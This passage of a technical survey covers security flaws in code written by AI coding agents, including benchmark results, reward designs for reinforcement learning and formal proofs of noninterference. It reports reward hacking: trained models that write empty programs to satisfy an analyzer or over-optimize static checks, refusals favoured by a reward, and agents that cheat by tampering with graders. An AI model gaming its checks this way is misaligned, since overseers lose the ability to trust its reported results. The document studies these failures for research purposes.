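| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
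| Claude Code | Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code | Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code | Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Between the two OpenAI models, the gap between functionality and security narrowed by one measure but not by another. The secure share of working patches rose by almost 12 points, but the difference between the functional and security scores stayed at about 48 points because both scores rose by about 14. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 121 working patches, of which 85 were insecure, and the newer GPT-6 Astra wrote 147, of which 86 were insecure. A working patch from GPT-6 Astra is therefore more likely to be secure, but someone who accepts every working patch would get about as many insecure ones from either model.

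Remembered fixes make the comparison between Fable 5.0 and Fable 5.1 less clear. Endor Labs confirmed 40 cases of copying for Fable 5.0 and 17 for Fable 5.1, and nearly all of the 17 were remembered fixes. If remembered fixes count as successes, the secure share rises only from 41% to 44%. The OpenAI comparison doesn't have this problem, since Endor Labs confirmed one case for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra.

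The improvement is larger over a longer period. On the leaderboard in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 78.2% on functionality and 10.6% on security in March 2026. Opus 5 later wrote working code slightly less often in the same framework, but its security score was three times as high. Endor Labs updated its checks and the framework in between, though these changes seem unlikely to explain a 22-point difference.

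Progress is less visible on some benchmarks than on others. In Le and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 each solved 83 of the 119 CWEval tasks, and their scores on SecCodeBench-V2 differed by half a point.

The secure share can also misrepresent progress, because better models solve harder tasks. If harder tasks have subtler flaws, a newer model's secure share could fall even if it did no worse on the easy tasks. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by comparing models only on tasks that all of them solved. On those tasks, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests a decline, but the comparison covers very few tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 in any framework.

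### Flaws that take two runs to show

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks can be seen in a single run, as can the Wagtail flaw and both attacks on the calculator. Injection, which includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting, is the largest group in Compagna's April report, with 70 of the 179 tasks. The 13 combinations of model and framework in that report averaged a security score of 5.9% on these tasks.

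Zhao and colleagues group three of the 79 weakness types in SusVibes as leaks through timing, caches and other observable behaviour. Two of them, observable differences in general (CWE-203) and timing differences (CWE-208), normally take two runs to detect. The third, sensitive information in a cache, can show up in one run if the cache returns another user's page. Each type has at least one task but probably not many, since the 186 tasks have about 201 weakness labels in total, an average of two to three per type.

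A few other types could involve comparing runs. Predictable random numbers may take several runs to detect, and so may some of the many kinds of leak labeled "exposure of sensitive information". But one request is enough to detect the leak in a task with that label from the home automation system Home Assistant. The flawed version let anyone on the network read the error log without logging in.

Le and colleagues' results suggest that CWEval also tests almost entirely for flaws that show in a single run. They built an automatic checker that searches the record of one execution at a time for crashes and 21 other signs of an attack, none of which involves timing. On CWEval's own tests, the checker's verdict matched the known answer 97.5% of the time. If many of those tests had depended on comparing executions, the checker would probably have missed them.

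SusVibes includes a timing leak like the one in the early-exit PIN check. The web framework Django deliberately makes a failed login take about as long for a username that doesn't exist as for one that does. Part of this protection is in the function `verify_password`, which has to do a dummy calculation if an account has no usable password. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. The function's results were still correct, but an attacker could time failed logins and discover that such an account existed.

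The name of the security test, `test_make_password_calls`, suggests that it counts calls to the function that does the slow calculation. If so, the test checks that a single run of the program does the calculation even when the program doesn't need the result. This check works only because the developers already knew about the leak and which function call would prevent it.

The Django case shows that an agent can write a timing leak into code that passes its functional tests, but not how often this happens. The overall scores are also a poor measure of the frequency, because a model that writes timing leaks in every password check could fail only a few more SusVibes tasks than a model that never does. To measure the frequency, researchers would need many tasks that handle secrets, such as password checks and cryptographic functions, and paired tests for each.

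### What the gap says about training on tests

Haynes concludes from the September scores that functional test suites are structurally poor at catching security flaws. One example is a bug in Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs. When a program copied an array onto itself, the old compiler stored the new length before moving the data, so bounds checks could pass when they should have failed. According to Haynes, every functional test still passes with this faulty ordering.

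However, the hidden tests that catch the bug are also unit tests, covering eight cases of the assignment that triggers it. Adding them to a unit-test reward would give the faulty compiler a lower reward than the correct one. The same is true of most flaws in these benchmarks, because a benchmark can count only the flaws that its tests detect. The low security scores are therefore mainly evidence that ordinary test suites omit security tests that someone could write, not evidence about leaks that no test of a single answer can catch.

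The gap also does not establish that training on tests made the models write insecure code. The human developers in SusVibes had an even larger gap without being trained on a unit-test reward. Their original code scores 100% on functionality and 0% on security because Zhao and colleagues selected tasks where this was the case. Because of this selection, the scores also don't estimate how often generated code is insecure in general.

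Models might write these flaws for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. They learned from code written by people, which contains the same mistakes. The requests also leave out the security requirements, and on BaxBench the score rose by 12 points when the prompt included them. On SusVibes, naming the weakness produced a much smaller gain, which suggests that agents often don't know how to avoid it in a particular project, or break something else when they try.

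Comparing successive models doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Zhao and colleagues take the results for the two Gemini models as a sign that current training for reasoning improves functionality but is not enough for security. Security scores on the Endor Labs leaderboard have risen since then, which could equally suggest that training helps. In both cases, the companies may have changed the models' size, data and security training at the same time. To isolate the effect of a unit-test reward, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and run the same hidden security tests on each.

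## Training experiments with tests, analyzers and attacks as rewards

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to running this experiment in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, but they checked the programs for security flaws with a static analyzer instead of hidden security tests. They trained one copy of the model with a reward based only on functional tests, and its code provides the most direct evidence on whether such training makes code more or less secure.

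### Functional tests as the only reward

Yao and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for code, and two sets of tasks. In SafeSQL, which has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, the model writes programs that query a database, where the danger is SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ covers many types of weakness, with 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. The reward was the pass rate on functional tests, or −1 if the program could not run.

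The table compares the models before and after training. The last column is the share of programs that work and have no detected flaw, divided by the share that work.

| Tasks | Model size | Programs that work | Programs with no flaw found | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5 billion | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 49% → 3% |
| SafeSQL | 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 45% → 7% |
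| SafeSQL | 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5 billion | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 29% → 12% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3 billion | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 39% → 27% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 37% → 37% |

In all six comparisons, the models wrote more working programs after training but fewer programs free of detected flaws. On SecCodePLT+, the largest model wrote more than twice as many working programs, and the share of them that were secure stayed the same. Mroueh's theorem predicts this pattern when secure and insecure programs earn the same reward.

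The SafeSQL results are much worse than the theorem predicts. The largest model wrote 50 working programs with no detected flaw before training and 3 afterwards. Yao and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the tests weren't neutral, because the model got the right answer more often when it pasted the user's input straight into the query, which is insecure. Training may also have amplified a small initial advantage for one way of writing queries. Every SafeSQL task needs a query, so one insecure way of writing them can lower the score across all the tasks.

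This is thin evidence for a general claim, because it comes from one paper about small models and concerns SQL injection, a flaw that shows in a single run. The analyzer is built to miss as few flaws as possible, so it probably raises some false alarms, and the true share of secure programs after training may be higher than 4%. But the same analyzer passed 88% of the largest model's SafeSQL programs before training, so false alarms alone probably don't explain the drop.

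Training on functional tests doesn't always damage qualities that the tests don't measure. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with programming-contest problems and checked whether the code met maintainability standards, such as labelling its data types. The share of code that met them rose from 14% to 15% for the middle-sized model and fell from 16% to 15% for the largest.

Two other papers include a model trained without their security reward, but neither used unit tests in its place. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead rewarded programs for resembling the original model's code, and the share of safe programs rose only slightly, from 47.6% to 48.1%. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a general reward model, which is trained to score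 answers. On 52 tasks in C and C++, the trained model's share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 28.9% to 26.9%, a difference of one task. It improved on two benchmarks that measure only security.

Yao and colleagues also trained models with both functional and security tests as the reward. On SafeSQL, the analyzer found no flaw in 89% of the largest model's programs, compared with 6% after training on functional tests alone. The reward didn't use the analyzer, so the model can't have learned to satisfy the analyzer specifically. On SecCodePLT+, the improvement was smaller, from 35% to 47%. A unit-test reward can therefore teach a model to avoid SQL injection if someone writes tests for SQL injection.

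### Static analyzers as rewards

Security tests take work to write for every task, and an analyzer can check any program in a language it supports. The main method in Yao and colleagues' paper, REAL, therefore combines functional tests with their analyzer:

reward = α · q + (1 − α) · f

Here q is 1 if the analyzer finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, f is the pass rate on functional tests, and α sets their relative weight. A program that can't run gets −1. To find SQL injection, the analyzer traces user input through the code to database commands and reports a flaw if it finds a path where nothing makes the input safe.

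Both parts of the reward are necessary. In early experiments with only q, the model learned to write empty programs or just comments, which contain no flaws. With both parts, the share of the largest model's programs that worked and passed the analyzer rose from 59% to 86% on SafeSQL and from 11% to 62% on SecCodePLT+. These scores may be too high, because training and evaluation used the same analyzer.

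SecureCodeRL shows that a security term in a reward may have no effect. Its reward is 0.6 times a functional score plus 0.4 times a score from Bandit. The functional score gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and the rest in proportion to the tests passed. In a pilot on 20 programming-contest problems, Bandit flagged nothing in any model's programs, so the security term was 0.4 for every program and didn't affect which ones scored higher.

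*SecureCodeRL* benchmarked three models before its pilot. StarCoder2 had the highest share of programs without security findings (99.7%) but solved the fewest problems (1.3%).

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate answers that go through the relevant security rules before giving any code. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer checked code for flaws, unit tests checked whether it worked, and language models judged whether answers helped attackers or refused harmless requests. With one exception, an answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the checks for its task and 0 otherwise.

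The model had learned that writing no code was always "secure", so Liu and colleagues gave full reward on secure-coding tasks only for answers that contained secure code. A refusal got 0.8, since some requests were malicious and a refusal is better than insecure code. Refusing still gets a higher average reward than attempting the task when the model writes secure code in less than 80% of its attempts, because the average reward for attempting equals the share of attempts that succeed.

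Other tasks in the mixture penalized needless refusals, and this seems to have worked. On 589 harmless coding requests, the share that the 14-billion-parameter model answered with secure code rose from 83.9% to 97.3%. Liu and colleagues also applied SafeCoder, an older method, to the same model. The resulting model scored 97.9% on the security benchmark CodeLMSec but answered only 26.3% of the harmless requests in another test.

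### Learned judges of source code

An analyzer finds only the patterns in its rules and can be slow. A language model trained on examples of vulnerable code may recognize more patterns, and it can read an isolated function that an analyzer can't compile. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the security judge for their method, SecCoderX. The judge receives a program and a type of weakness to look for, then decides whether the program has that weakness.

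For a correctly formatted answer, the reward is

reward = 1 + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

The security term v is 2 if the judge calls the program secure and 0 otherwise. The other terms compare the program with one the original model wrote for the same task. The length term l is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or at most 50% longer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

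Suppose the original program is insecure. Repeating it unchanged earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A repaired version of the same length, with s = 0.9, earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 · 1.9 = 7.8. An empty program, which the judge would classify as secure, earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3 if s is 0. The formula thus discourages the empty programs that were a problem for REAL, but it doesn't check whether the code works.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the judge found 81% of the vulnerable programs, but 41% of its alarms were false. SecCoderX still raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's average share of safe programs on two benchmarks from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%.

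These rewards give one number to a whole program, although a flaw may depend on a few characters. Quan and colleagues instead assign rewards to individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. After the model has written a program, a stronger "teacher" model marks the tokens that implement some protection, such as a check on the length of a buffer. The teacher also decides whether the program contains any vulnerabilities. For each token,

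reward = original reward + α if the token is marked − c/L if the program is vulnerable

The original reward comes from a general reward model. The program's L tokens share a penalty c, which depends on the number and severity of its vulnerabilities. A model could in principle exploit this formula by adding needless checks, since each marked token receives a reward of α.

Quan and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples of finding and repairing flaws, which raised its score on the 52 C and C++ tasks from 28.9% to 32.7% (17 tasks). Subsequent reinforcement learning lowered the score to 30.8% (16 tasks) without the token rewards and raised it to 38.5% (20 tasks) with them, a difference of four tasks.

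*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) scores code at an intermediate scale, block by block, as the model writes it. Most of its training data pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version. In the vulnerable version, the blocks that the repair changed count as vulnerable and the rest as safe. Each block's score r is the estimated probability that the block is safe minus the estimated probability that it is vulnerable, so r lies between −1 and 1.

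A program's overall score is a weighted average of its block scores. Each block's weight is proportional to exp(−r/τ), where r is the block's score and τ controls how much extra weight risky blocks get. With τ = 1 and two blocks scoring 0.9 and −0.9, the ordinary average is 0, but the weighted average is −0.64 because the risky block gets 86% of the weight. One dangerous block can therefore outweigh several harmless ones.

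PurpCode, SecCoderX and SRCode (Quan and colleagues) improved some security measures much more than others. The next table gives scores before and after the full training. The third column shows the share of programs in which a static checker found no flaw, and the fourth shows the score on CWEval, which runs functional and security tests.

| Method | Model size | Static checker | CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
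| PurpCode | 14 billion | 39.6% → 98.4% (CodeLMSec) | 48% → 52% (Python) |
| SecCoderX | 7 billion | 61.5% → 69.4% (CyberSecEval) | 32.9% → 34.3% (five languages) |
| SRCode | 7 billion | 75.9% → 88.7% (CodeLMSec) | 28.9% → 38.5% (C and C++) |

The contrast is greatest for PurpCode. Its model went from failing most of CodeLMSec to passing almost all of it, but gained only one task out of 25 on CWEval. CWEval is harder because programs must work as well as be secure, and 25 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. (SecCoderX's CWEval score includes partial credit for passing some of the functional tests.) Even so, a high score from one static checker is weak evidence that programs will withstand attacks.

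### Attacks without expected answers

Le and colleagues, whose measurements of GPT-5.4 appeared earlier, built FALCON, a security signal that relies on running the code. One language model attacks the program, and a separate verifier examines the record of each attack.

The attacker receives the task description, the new code and the name of a function, method or class that the code changed. It writes five to ten short scripts that each call this target with a hostile input or in a hostile environment. For example, if a function should serve files only from one folder, a script could create a file with a distinctive marker outside that folder, request it with a path such as "../private.txt", and record what the function returns.

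The script differs from a unit test mainly in that it doesn't state what the function should return. This avoids a common source of errors, because language models are often wrong about what a correct program would do. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps in existing test suites failed on the correct program.

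An attack script can also mislead the verifier. If the script itself opens the private file and prints the marker, a safe function will appear to leak it. Le and colleagues therefore check each script against nine rules before running it and reject it if, for example, it redefines the target or performs the dangerous operation itself. Three more rules use the record of function calls to confirm that the script reached the target and that the target caused the suspicious event. On SusVibes, these rules rejected 11.4% of 24,515 scripts.

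The verifier then examines each remaining record in up to three stages:

1. If the target crashed with a memory error, the program is insecure.
2. If any of 21 detectors finds the sign of a successful attack, such as the marker in the output, the program is insecure. A simple rule clears records that contain nothing suspicious.
3. If the record is still undecided, a language model reads it and decides.

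A program fails if it receives a single insecure verdict. The model that wrote the code then receives the script, the record and the reason, which identify the exact input that caused the problem.

Reading a record is easier than reading code because the judge has to assess only one thing that happened instead of everything that could happen. On CWEval's tests with known answers, GPT-5.2 judged 88.0% of records correctly, but only 61.2% of programs when it read their source code. CodeQL, a widely used static analyzer, was right 56.7% of the time. The three-stage verifier was right over 98% of the time and cost less than having GPT-5.2 judge every record, since its first two stages need no language model.

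### Repair with different security signals

Le and colleagues first used FALCON to repair programs without changing the model's weights. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a solution to each CWEval task, then revised it in up to five rounds of feedback. They compared FALCON with three other sources of feedback: CodeQL, a language model judging the source code, and an attacker that wrote ordinary security tests with expected outputs. The held-out security score came from CWEval's own tests, which none of the feedback sources used.

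| Feedback | Change in the signal's own secure rate | Change in held-out security score |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model judging source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Attacker's tests with expected outputs | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the held-out score rose from 73 tasks (61.34%) to 103 (86.55%). The source-code judge's verdicts showed steady progress, but the gains and losses cancelled out, as the model solved six more tasks in Python, four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have believed that 16% more of the programs had become secure.

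If one of the attacker's ordinary tests has a wrong expected output, a correct program can fail it, and the model may then break the program to pass. This attacker also ran the code on hostile inputs, but the held-out score on the Go tasks still fell from 47% to 32% over the five rounds.

FALCON helped less with large projects. On SusVibes, repair raised the security scores of four models by 3.2 to 5.0 points, averaged over three agent frameworks. The highest average after repair was only 25.3%.

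### Training with different security rewards

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a security signal than five rounds of repair do, because thousands of updates favour whatever raises the score. Le and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on SecCodePLT+, with a reward that weighted the functional pass rate and a security score equally. For the security score, they tried FALCON, REAL's analyzer, SecCodePRM and the average of each pair, with three training runs for each combination. The held-out scores came from the benchmark's own functional and security tests.

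| Security reward | Held-out score, 3 billion | Held-out score, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

The reward rose steadily in every case, but the smaller model's held-out score eventually fell when it trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone. The model had over-optimized the security signal, raising its reward in ways that didn't make its programs better.

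Le and colleagues suggest that static analysis can reward superficial changes that remove a warning but leave the flaw in place. They don't report which changes the models learned. REAL's analyzer uses rules of thumb to recognize code that makes an input safe, so a model might learn to write code that matches these rules without making the input safe.

REAL's measured performance also depends on the judge. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the 3-billion-parameter model's programs on this benchmark worked and passed the analyzer. The model that Le and colleagues trained scored 39% under the benchmark's tests. The two groups used different training algorithms, so the judge may not account for the entire difference.

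Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM did not help, which suggests that combining two flawed signals doesn't necessarily correct their errors. Adding FALCON to either one did help. One plausible reason is that the three signals fail in different ways. FALCON penalizes a program only after a successful attack, while an analyzer or a learned judge can flag risky code that no attack script exploited.

Le and colleagues did not train a model on functional tests alone, so their results show which security reward worked best but not how much any of them improved on that baseline. Yao and colleagues, who used the same benchmark but a different judge, report results that suggest the improvement could be large.

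Models can also raise a score by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that grades the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) lists rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Rates can be much higher when the task is to break into a system. In Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), 37.1% of the passes by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Developers who reward passing tests therefore need to check how a model passed them,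 or they may be training it to cheat.

### The PIN check under an attack-based reward

FALCON's results count against the broadest version of the claim that test-based rewards can't capture security. Its scripts are ordinary tests, since each runs the program on a chosen input and the verifier checks the result. Training with them produced safer programs than training with either of two rewards based on the source code. For flaws that show in a single run, the main difficulty is finding the right inputs and judging the results correctly, and FALCON made progress on both.

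During training, FALCON gives a program a security score of 0 if the target crashes or a detector finds a successful attack, and 1 in every other case, even if no script reached the target or the verifier couldn't decide. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would penalize correct code and push the model towards overcautious programs that don't work.

Attacks break more programs when the attacker writes more scripts. When GPT-5.4 wrote one script for each CWEval task, it broke 20% of the programs that another copy of GPT-5.4 had written. With 10 to 20 scripts per task, it broke 40%. Many programs that survived a single script were therefore insecure. In the training experiment, the attacker was a much weaker model, and it wrote one fixed set of scripts for each task before training began. The model being trained could learn to resist those scripts and remain vulnerable to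 others.

More scripts would not expose the early-exit PIN check, because none of the 21 detectors compares two runs. The detector closest to a leak test searches the output for a planted secret, which the early-exit version never prints. Both versions of the PIN check pass their functional tests and trigger no detector, so both earn a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

The third stage is unlikely to help, because it is instructed to call a program insecure only if the record contains a concrete event, such as a secret leaving the target. The training reward also leaves this stage out. FALCON's rules include only one comparison between calls, which accepts different outputs from repeated calls to an encryption function as a sign of safety.

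The rewards computed from source code could still miss the early exit. REAL's list of weakness types doesn't include timing. A learned judge such as SecCoderX's might detect the pattern if its training data included enough examples. None of these papers reports separate results for timing leaks, so their security scores could rise even if the models write early exits just as often.

FALCON could include a paired test without being redesigned. One script can call a function twice with different secrets and record both step counts, and a 22nd detector could report any difference that the program is not allowed to reveal. Le and colleagues would have to change two of the attacker's instructions, which limit each script to one hostile input and forbid it to depend on the clock. Counting steps instead of seconds would satisfy the second rule. None of the training experiments described here used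 a paired test.

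## Proofs that a program leaks nothing, and what they have missed

Tests would almost never expose the login function with one hidden trigger, but anyone who reads its code can find the line responsible. Proof methods make this reading systematic. They work from the program's text, so one proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think to try. As with paired tests, someone has to supply the labels and the permitted releases, and the proof holds only for those choices.

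### Rules for labelled variables

A security type system labels every variable as secret or public and checks the source code against a few rules before the program runs:

- A value is secret if the program computes it from anything secret.
- The program may not store a secret value in a public variable.
- Inside a branch or loop with a secret condition, the program may not change any public variable.

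Taint tracking missed program 1 of the guessing game, but the third rule catches it because both assignments to the public y are inside a branch on the secret x. The checker analyzes both sides of the branch, so it doesn't have to infer what the other side would have done.

To apply the rules to the PIN check, we add a public variable that counts steps, since the attacker can see the count. In the early-exit version, the program reaches the second digit only if the first one matched. The PIN therefore decides whether the program adds another step, which breaks the third rule. The all-digits version always runs its loop four times, so counting its steps breaks no rule.

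Its answer does, however. `difference` depends on the PIN, so `difference == 0` is secret too, and the second rule forbids returning it. The programmer has to mark that line as a permitted release. A simple checker then accepts the line without checking that it reveals only whether the guess was right. Sabelfeld and Myers' type system is stricter and doesn't let a program change a secret before releasing a fact about it. This rules out the rogue payroll program, which overwrites the salaries before publishing their average.

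These rules guarantee noninterference when there are no marked releases. Consider two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets. Their public variables start equal. A branch on a public condition goes the same way in both runs, and any value assigned to a public variable comes from public data, so it is the same in both. A branch on a secret may go different ways, but neither side can change anything public. The public variables therefore stay equal throughout.

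This argument assumes that both runs finish. Without the step counter, the rules accept a program that loops forever if a secret bit is 1, as long as the loop changes nothing public.

The rules also reject some harmless programs:

```python
if pin == "0000":
    message = "Please try again"
else:
    message = "Please try again"
```

The outsider sees the same message whatever the PIN is, but the program changes a public variable inside a branch on a secret. A checker could allow identical lines, but some false alarms would remain, as they do with taint tracking, and the programmer would have to rewrite the code or mark an exception.

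In return, the method works on large programs, because the checker needs only the labels and looks at each line separately. HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, is an example. Its developers wrote most of it in F\*, a language for programs that come with proofs, and gave secret numbers a type that the code can't branch on. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library has 245,000 lines of F\*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

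### A proof about two PINs

Self-composition avoids these false alarms by proving the requirement on pairs of runs directly. Here is the all-digits check again, with a step counter and PINs of any length:

```python
def check(pin, guess):
    i = steps = difference = 0
    while i < len(guess):
        difference |= int(pin[i]) ^ int(guess[i])
        steps += 1
        i += 1
    return difference == 0, steps
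```

The doubled program `check_pair` from earlier returns False when two PINs expose a leak. To prove that there is no leak, a solver has to show that no input makes `check_pair` return False.

With four digits, the solver can treat the loop as four copies of its body. For PINs of any length n, it needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Here the invariant is

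steps = i and i ≤ n

The invariant is true at the start, when steps and i are both 0. Each pass adds 1 to both, and a pass begins only when i is less than n, so the invariant stays true. The loop ends when i reaches n, so steps = n at the end. Both copies therefore take n steps whatever the two PINs are, so this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

The claim is false for the early-exit version, so no invariant can prove it. A solver searching for two PINs that both differ from the guess but give different counts might return the familiar pair 1234 and 0234, with the guess 0000. A developer can run this counterexample as a paired test to confirm the leak.

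Finding invariants is often the hardest part, and a person may have to supply them. If an invariant is too weak, the proof fails even though the program is safe, so a failed proof is not always evidence of a leak. For example, the invariant "i ≤ n" alone does not constrain `steps` when the loop ends, so the solver may report a leak with 3 steps in one copy and 7 in the other, which no real run can produce.

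Tools based on this idea mostly handle individual functions. One of them, ct-verif, has proved that functions from OpenSSL and several other cryptographic libraries are constant-time.

For a finite model of a system, such as a small protocol, a model checker can explore every reachable pair of states, so nobody has to supply invariants. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes observational determinism in the logic HyperLTL as

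∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the public input, o is the output, and G means "at every moment". The drawback is that a model with a million states can have a trillion pairs of states. Generalized noninterference is even harder to check, because its formula switches from "for every run" to "there is a run". Finkbeiner explains that each such switch adds another exponential to the complexity of checking.

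### Reasoning about both copies in step

The proof for the all-digits version required calculating exactly how many steps each copy takes, which is easy for this loop but can be difficult in general. Suppose the function first cleans up the guess with a routine whose running time depends on the guess in a complicated way. If the copies run one after the other, the solver would need a formula for that time, even though both copies receive the same public guess and so spend the same time on the routine.

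A relational logic avoids this by pairing each line in one copy with the same line in the other. Nick Benton introduced the first, relational Hoare logic, in 2004. For the PIN check, the proof only has to maintain the relation

i_a = i_b and steps_a = steps_b

where a and b stand for the two copies. The clean-up routine works on the same guess in both copies and takes the same time, so the relation still holds afterwards. Each pass through the loop then adds the same amount to both sides. The loops also end together, because their length depends only on the guess.

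With the early exit, the proof fails at the line that causes the leak. When the copies compare `pin[i]` with `guess[i]`, one may return while the other continues, and the relation no longer holds. A person usually has to choose the relation and decide how to pair the lines, which is harder when the two copies follow different paths. As with self-composition, someone who can't complete the proof may simply have chosen the wrong relation.

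Most relational logics compare a fixed number of runs, so they can't handle generalized noninterference, which requires a further run to exist. Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026), in *Hyper Separation Logic*, allow any mixture of "for every run" and "there is a run". Their logic also covers programs that allocate memory as they go, as most ordinary software does. Its statements have the form

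[P] C [Q]

where C is a piece of code, and P and Q are conditions on sets of states. The statement is true if, for every set of starting states that meets P, the set of all states C can reach from them meets Q. For the PIN check, P would be "any two states have the same guess, which is right in both or wrong in both", and Q would be "any two states have the same number of steps". For generalized noninterference, Q would be "for any two states, there is a third with the secret of the first and the public output of the second".

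The logic also has a rule for reusing proofs. If a proof about a function mentions only the memory that the function uses, the proof remains valid inside a larger program, and facts about the rest of the memory still hold. Gospodinov and colleagues use this rule to prove generalized noninterference for a program that calls two functions and adds their results. They also prove in Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof checker, that any statement derived in the logic is true. But their worked example has only three commands, and the logic has not yet been shown to work on software of realistic size.

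### Running a public copy and a secret copy

Secure multi-execution, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens introduced in 2010, enforces noninterference while the program runs, without a proof about the program. The system runs two copies of the program, one for the public and one for people who may see the secrets. The public copy receives the public inputs and a dummy value in place of each secret, and the public sees only this copy's output. The other copy receives the real secrets, and the system discards any output it produces for the public.

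The public output can't depend on the secrets, because the copy of the program that produces it runs on dummy values instead. If the program was already safe, the dummy values don't change what outsiders see. Unlike a type system, this method therefore accepts the program that always shows "Please try again". A program that leaks keeps running, but its public output may be wrong.

The PIN check is one of the programs it breaks. If the dummy PIN is 0000, a customer whose real PIN is 1234 enters it correctly and is rejected. To fix this, the system would have to give the public copy the one fact it may release, which is whether the guess is right. But some code then has to compute that fact from the real PIN, and if that code uses the early exit, the timing leak returns.

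The method works much better on the payroll program. For salaries of 2 and 3, a trusted routine computes the average and gives the public copy two dummy salaries of 2.5. An honest program then publishes 2.5. The rogue program overwrites both salaries with the first one, but it also publishes 2.5, so the attack doesn't reveal the first salary.

A person has to supply the labels, the dummy values and any trusted routine for permitted releases. Running the program with two labels takes about twice as much computing, and additional labels take more. The system should run the public copy first, because otherwise outsiders may have to wait for the secret copy and could learn something from the delay. FlowFox, a research version of Firefox, applies the method to the scripts on web pages, so it can handle large, untidy programs that nobody has tried to verify.

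### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of noninterference for a complete piece of software is for seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating-system core that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C enforce an information-flow policy. If the policy doesn't let one program send information to another, the second can't learn the first one's secrets through the kernel.

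Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the chain of proofs behind this result. One proof shows that the C code behaves as a more abstract specification requires, and another shows that the machine code implements the C code. Because the kernel's runs are among those that the specification permits, the team could prove noninterference for the specification and conclude that it also holds for the code. They needed a form of noninterference that always holds for a subset of the permitted runs if it holds for all of them, which generalized noninterference does not.

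Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it took about 25 person-years to design, write and document the kernel and prove it correct, including much new research and many new tools. The correctness proof had about 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of C, or roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code. These figures don't include the information-flow proof.

Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel all work correctly. Their 2013 slides, *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, also limit the result to single-core systems. Later work has relaxed some of these restrictions. According to the project's list, *What the Proofs Assume*, users with certain processors and the right settings no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies the compiler's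 output. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the company Proofcraft has also extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm processors.

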